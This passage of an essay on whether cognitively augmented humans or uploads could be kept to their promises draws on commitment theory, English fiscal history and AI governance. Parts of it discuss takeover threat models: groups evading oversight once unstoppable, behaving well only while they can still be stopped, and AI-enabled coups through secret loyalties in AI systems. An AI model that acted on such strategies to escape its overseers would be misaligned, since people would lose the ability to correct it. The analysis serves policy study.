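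Harris's point about freedom is strongest against compulsory treatment. It is weaker against requiring treatment only for those who want to join a very powerful group, because people who value their freedom to do wrong can stay out. His point about anger is harder to answer. So far, there is also little evidence that any treatment reliably improves character. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made men entrust more money to strangers. A replication by Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, published in 2020, found no such effect overall.

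Someone would also have to decide which traits count as moral. A government that paid for augmentation might regard loyalty to itself as a virtue, and a religious movement might choose obedience to its leaders. Parents choosing embryos might prefer a competitive child to a generous one. The people making these choices would have ordinary human faults, and their mistakes could be hard to reverse. Bostrom's democratic override would help only while enough voters could still recognize the mistake. If the treatment made people content with their new values, they would probably vote to keep them.

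Even designers with good intentions could choose the wrong traits to enhance. When Proto and colleagues grouped students by conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and a sense of duty, the more conscientious groups cooperated less. The researchers had suspected that caution, one part of the trait, might make people unwilling to risk trusting a partner.

### Who would want to join?

Unlike Bendahan's leaders, the members of an augmented group would probably have chosen to lead. In a 2020 essay on reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann warned that people who are strongly manipulative, narcissistic, remorseless and cruel for pleasure may be especially likely to seek power. They recommended research into tests for these traits that such people could not easily fake.

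A modest difference in ambition can greatly change a group's makeup. Suppose 1% of the public have strongly malevolent traits and are ten times as likely as others to apply for augmentation. They would make up about 9% of applicants, or 18 out of 200 if a clinic chose at random. If the clinic then used a test that rejects 80% of malevolent applicants and 10% of the others, a group of 200 who passed would still contain about four malevolent people and have only a 1% chance of containing none. A group of ten would have an 80% chance of containing none, but any malevolent member would have a larger share of the power.

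More tests would help if they measured different things. An applicant who has learned to give the right answers to one questionnaire will probably do well on the next, so the clinic may learn more from records of past conduct and interviews with former colleagues. The clinic should also test applicants before treating them, since augmentation could make them much better liars.

### Would their values survive?

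A person could pass every test before being augmented and still have their values change afterward. Existing treatments can change what people want. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping in about 17% of those taking dopamine agonists, which they took to help them move, compared with 7% of the other patients. The researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

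People might refuse an upgrade that would change what they care about, which is one reason for optimism. A reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* noted that a perfectly rational agent with a fixed goal would not knowingly change that goal, but he had seen no evidence that minds which alter themselves tend to become such agents. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not like this. People want many conflicting things, and an upgrade that changed the balance between them might not feel like a change of values.

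Small risks would also add up. If each upgrade had a 95% chance of preserving a person's concern for outsiders, and the risks were independent, that concern would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 upgrades.

Some changes might be improvements. An augmented person might notice that one of her old beliefs rested on prejudice, or come to care about people she used to ignore. But if she told ordinary people that their objections to her plans were morally mistaken, they might not be able to follow her reasons. They would then have trouble telling whether she had learned something or had come to care less about them.

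Researchers could study part of this question before anyone became powerful. They could measure how a few volunteers behaved towards strangers before and after a treatment, then wait several years before treating more people. They could start with treatments that wear off, and give volunteers authority over small projects to see whether they abused it. Uploads would be easier to study, because researchers could put copies of the same mind in different situations and stop the experiment if something went wrong.

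None of these trials could reproduce the situation that matters most, in which nobody can stop the augmented people any longer. While researchers can still end the experiment, a volunteer who wants power has the same reason to behave well as an honest one, and a cleverer volunteer is more likely to realise this.

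## How could outsiders hold such a group to its promises?

Outsiders who cannot judge a group's character could still rely on its promises if breaking them would leave the group worse off than keeping them. Economists call such a promise a credible commitment. The difficulty is that a group makes promises when it needs something from outsiders, and it may no longer need anything from them when it has to keep those promises. For example, a clinic that wants permission to augment two hundred people will agree to almost any condition, but twenty years later those people may be able to ignore the government that gave permission.

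Even an honest group would have trouble proving that it could be trusted. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) examines why voters may refuse to give a leader powers that they would want a well-meaning leader to have. A badly motivated leader can say the same things, so a good one has no easy way to show that he is different. An augmented group that meant well would therefore have its own reason to accept limits, especially limits that a dishonest group would be unwilling to accept.

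### How much a promise can bear

Suppose a group could gain g once by breaking a promise, and outsiders would then make it lose c in every later period. Most groups care less about later losses than about immediate ones. If the next period counts for δ when the present one counts for 1, the group's total loss is:

cδ + cδ² + cδ³ + … = cδ ÷ (1 − δ)

The group does better by keeping its word as long as g is no larger than this.

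| Penalty per period (c) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Largest gain the group would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

Augmented people who expected to live for centuries might give more weight to future penalties, which would make their promises stronger. But if outsiders could not punish the group at all, patience would give it no reason to keep its promises unless breaking them would itself harm the group, as a ruler loses revenue when he ruins the people he taxes.

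Outsiders also have to notice a breach and respond together. If they noticed only one breach in ten, the average penalty would fall to a tenth. Responding together matters too. If ten countries can each impose a penalty of 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the limit is 9 when all ten respond to a breach against any of them. It falls to 0.9 when each responds only to breaches against itself, and the group can then cheat them one at a time.

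### How English kings became better borrowers

European kings faced this problem when they borrowed money. A king who did not repay would have trouble borrowing again, so concern for his reputation should have kept him honest. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains why it often didn't. A king who might lose his throne in a war cared little about loans he might want in ten years (a low δ in the formula). Kings also cheated lenders they could replace. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the country's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun lending on a larger scale.

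In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders did not get it back until 1628, after his death.

In 1688, opponents of James II drove him from the throne with the help of a Dutch army, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. North and Weingast argue that the new arrangements made it much harder for a king to break a promise on his own. He needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could check how he spent the money, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. The Bank of England, which opened in 1694, could not lend to him without Parliament's approval. Parliament represented people who could lose wealth if the king broke his promises, and they had recently shown that they could remove a king.

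Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue this shows that lenders trusted the new government far more than the old one.

The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain also paid at least as much interest as European countries with weaker property protection. Cox (2012) argues more narrowly that the revolution fundamentally affected a smaller range of transactions. The growth of the debt is stronger evidence because people lent willingly, and investors took up the Bank's entire first loan within two weeks.

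Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point, but they attribute the change to Parliament's greater ability to enforce existing laws rather than to new legal rules. Parliament had already abolished the Star Chamber, the king's most notorious court, in 1641, and in 1667 Charles II had reluctantly accepted a commission to check his government's accounts. A fourteenth-century statute called for a parliament every year. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 added only that parliaments ought to meet "frequently", yet Parliament has met every year since. They cite the historian Clayton Roberts, who attributed the frequent meetings to the government's need for money.

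If Pincus and Robinson are right, a well-written charter for an augmented group would do little by itself. English kings kept to the rules because they needed taxes that only Parliament could grant. North and Weingast add that with a standing army, the Crown might well have won its earlier struggles with Parliament.

### Why a ruler may need people who can remove him

Even a king who could defy Parliament would need soldiers. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a ruler who has to fight a challenger from time to time and pays captains to support him. The captains fight first and get their reward afterwards, when the ruler may be tempted to keep it.

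In Myerson's main example, the ruler collects 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side brings 30 captains. The ruler must pay each captain 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, which leaves him 15. After allowing for interest and the risk of defeat, this future income is worth 100 to him today. If he stopped paying, he would keep all 90 a year until the next challenger arrived and beat him, and that is worth 360. The captains can foresee that he would stop paying, so they will not fight for him.

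The ruler can solve the problem by letting his captains meet as a court that will depose him as soon as he cheats any of them. He then gains nothing by cheating, so he pays them and they fight for him, which means that giving them the power to remove him makes him stronger.

A court that can only refuse to fight for the ruler next time is much less useful, because its threat weakens as challengers become rarer. In the same example, a ruler with this weaker court can credibly promise his supporters at most 80% of his revenue if challengers come every five years on average, but at most 2% if they come once in a thousand years. A group that had defeated all its rivals would be close to the second case. Meng's *Accessing the State* similarly concludes that institutions in dictatorships restrain a leader only when they strengthen his possible challengers by giving other members of the elite access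 to the state.

Myerson's ruler bargains only with his supporters. These captains might let him rob every farmer in the country as long as he paid them.

### What would survive a large gap in ability?

Most of the conditions that held English kings to their promises could disappear if the rulers were far more capable than everyone else.

| English kings after 1688 | A dominant augmented group |
|---|---|
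| They needed taxes and loans. | It might produce what it needs with machines or uploads. |
| They needed soldiers, who could change sides. | Machines might do its fighting. |
| Parliament could examine their spending. | Its plans might be too complicated for outsiders to follow. |
| Their opponents had already removed two kings. | Nobody would have removed such a group before. |
| They needed ministers and supporters. | Its members might still need one another. |

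The members' need for one another is the condition most likely to last, but it might end too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from the public or the wider elite. An augmented leader with enough obedient machines would not need the other 199 members. Until then, the group might contain something like Myerson's court, and outsiders would benefit if some members of that court cared about them.

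Broad membership could help hold such a group to its promises. If a group of two hundred came from twenty countries, a plan to seize one country's land would threaten some members' families. A large group would also find it harder to keep a plot secret, since any member might reveal it.

But plotters could tell only a few members about their plans and avoid those most likely to object. Members might also grow closer to each other than to the people they came from, since they would share work, abilities and perhaps very long lives. Requiring nine tenths of the members to approve any major decision would stop a small faction, but it would not help if nearly all of them stood to gain at outsiders' expense.

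### Approval one step at a time

Outsiders could also allow augmentation only in stages. A public body would have to approve each new treatment, and it would refuse anyone who had abused the last one. Outsiders could impose this penalty without using force as long as the group needed their laboratories or their consent. It would stop working after the final stage, because there would be no further treatment to withhold.

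The public body would also have to end the stages while ordinary people could still control the augmented group. If people could control others up to twice as able as themselves, and each treatment raised ability by 20%, three treatments would multiply ability by about 1.7 and four by about 2.1. The fourth would exceed the limit even though it looked just like the other three. Since nobody knows where the limit is, the body would have to stop well before its best guess, while the treatments still seemed safe and patients were asking for more.

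Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried setting stages for itself in a 2023 policy that defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

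Competition had raised the gain from breaking the promise, while the penalty was mostly damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, so the company can rewrite it. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. In August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so.

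The industry's newest promise has the same weakness. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the auditors can stop a company from doing anything.

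### Rivals and shared technology

A second augmented group could punish the first when ordinary people no longer could. Governments might license several groups and ensure that none controlled anything essential by itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, recommend something similar to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers and to oversee the leading projects more closely. They also want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties.

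Many of these measures would carry over to augmented people. A government could take advice from members of three groups instead of one, and could test uploads for hidden loyalties before letting them run a power grid. But whoever appoints the inspectors would gain power too. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a cynical leader could use such safeguards to put his own allies in charge of the laboratories. This would be harder if rival parties or several countries each appointed some of the inspectors.

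Rivals also have to want to protect outsiders. Suppose one of three groups plans to take 30 units of outsiders' property. The other two could stop it, but the first group could offer them 10 each to do nothing and still keep 10. To get their help, outsiders would have to offer each of the two more than 10. Similarly, rival European powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part.

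Sharing the technology would reduce the number of people who need protection. A licence might require a group to deposit full instructions for each treatment with public institutions before using it. But the group could leave out a crucial detail that perhaps only people of similar ability would notice. Even with complete instructions, latecomers would need time to catch up, and a short delay would leave them far behind when abilities are growing quickly. Wide access would also give more people the ability to cause mass death, which is what worried Persson and Savulescu about cognitive enhancement.

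### Finding out what the group intends

Outsiders could demand to inspect the group's accounts, laboratories and computers. This would help against crude cheating, such as a hidden weapons factory. It would help less against a plan whose harm came from the combined effect of many decisions that each looked harmless. Outsiders could hire augmented auditors to look for such effects, but they would then have to trust the auditors.

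With a reliable lie detector, outsiders could ask the group's members whether they were keeping their promises. Bostrom listed such a device among the technologies that might help a singleton form, but outsiders could also use it on the rulers. Present methods are far too inaccurate for this. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical organisation with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent employees.

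Even a perfect detector would reveal only what members intended on the day of the test. A member might sincerely promise to respect outsiders' property, then change her mind after her next upgrade or after realising that nobody could stop her. Outsiders would need to repeat the test regularly, and the group would have to keep agreeing to take it. An honest group would lose little by agreeing, so a refusal would be a useful warning if it came while outsiders could still act on it.

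### Giving outsiders wealth and votes

Outsiders could ask for a share of the gains in advance. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires this when a project puts everyone at risk. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would share the risk from it.

Competitors might accept such a deal more easily before they know who will win. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of having power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives. For the same reason, ten equally matched groups could all prefer an agreement to share. The share need not be large if the economy grows enough. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract of this kind, in which AI companies would promise now to give away part of any extremely large future profits.

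The promised payments would fall due just as the group became too strong for a court to compel it. Outsiders would be safer if they received assets at the start instead of a promise of later income. For example, if they owned and guarded the power stations that supplied the group's computers, they could still shut the computers down. This would work until the group built its own power stations. Shares in the group's company would protect outsiders less, because shareholders depend on the company to pay dividends and on courts to make it do so.

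Votes have a similar limitation, because somebody else would have to make augmented people accept the result if they lost. Bostrom meant his democratic override to be a clause in a superintelligence's own moral code, which the machine would want to follow, but augmented people would have no such built-in desire.

Bostrom did not specify who could vote. If every upload had a vote, a group with enough computers could win any election by copying a loyal member a few billion times. If uploads could not vote, a large part of the population might have no say in how it lived.

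Rulers have also found simpler ways to control elections. In the 1680s, the English Crown issued new charters to many towns that sent members to Parliament. North and Weingast report that those towns then elected 104 members, only one of whom belonged to the opposition Whigs. Outsiders who relied on an override would therefore need to control the voter list, the vote count, and some means of carrying out the decision.

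### Why the checks have to come first

All these arrangements require outsiders to have something the group needs or fears. Outsiders have the most to bargain with at the beginning, when a clinic still needs licences, money and patients. In 1660, Parliament brought back the monarchy without fixing the weaknesses that had led to civil war, and over the next 25 years the restored kings began encroaching on their subjects' rights again. In 1689, Parliament set out its terms while offering William and Mary the crown.

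Waiting is risky even if outsiders expect to stay strong for several more years. With a penalty of 1 in every future year and a δ of 0.9, a promise could withstand a temptation of 9. Now suppose the group expects outsiders' power to punish it to halve every year, so that the penalty would be 0.5 next year, 0.25 the year after and so on. The total becomes:

(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.5)² + (0.9 × 0.5)³ + … = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

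The promise has already lost about nine tenths of its strength while outsiders are still as strong as they were. The group may also have more to gain from breaking it over time, because if it promised a fixed share of its output, it has more to hand over each year. A dishonest group might do even better by behaving well until the penalty had almost disappeared. Outsiders would therefore do better to tie the checks to the group's abilities than to wait for it to misbehave.

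In their 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky compared the coming change to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom answered that people should try to climb aboard and take the driver's seat early, because it would become harder as the truck picked up speed.

Acting early has a drawback, because people know least about a technology when they can still change it easily, a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Strict rules written today might block a harmless treatment for dementia, miss the method that eventually matters, and drive clinics to countries without rules. If permission expired every year, outsiders could revise the conditions as they learned more, and permission would lapse if they couldn't agree. They would still need the power to close a clinic that carried on without permission.
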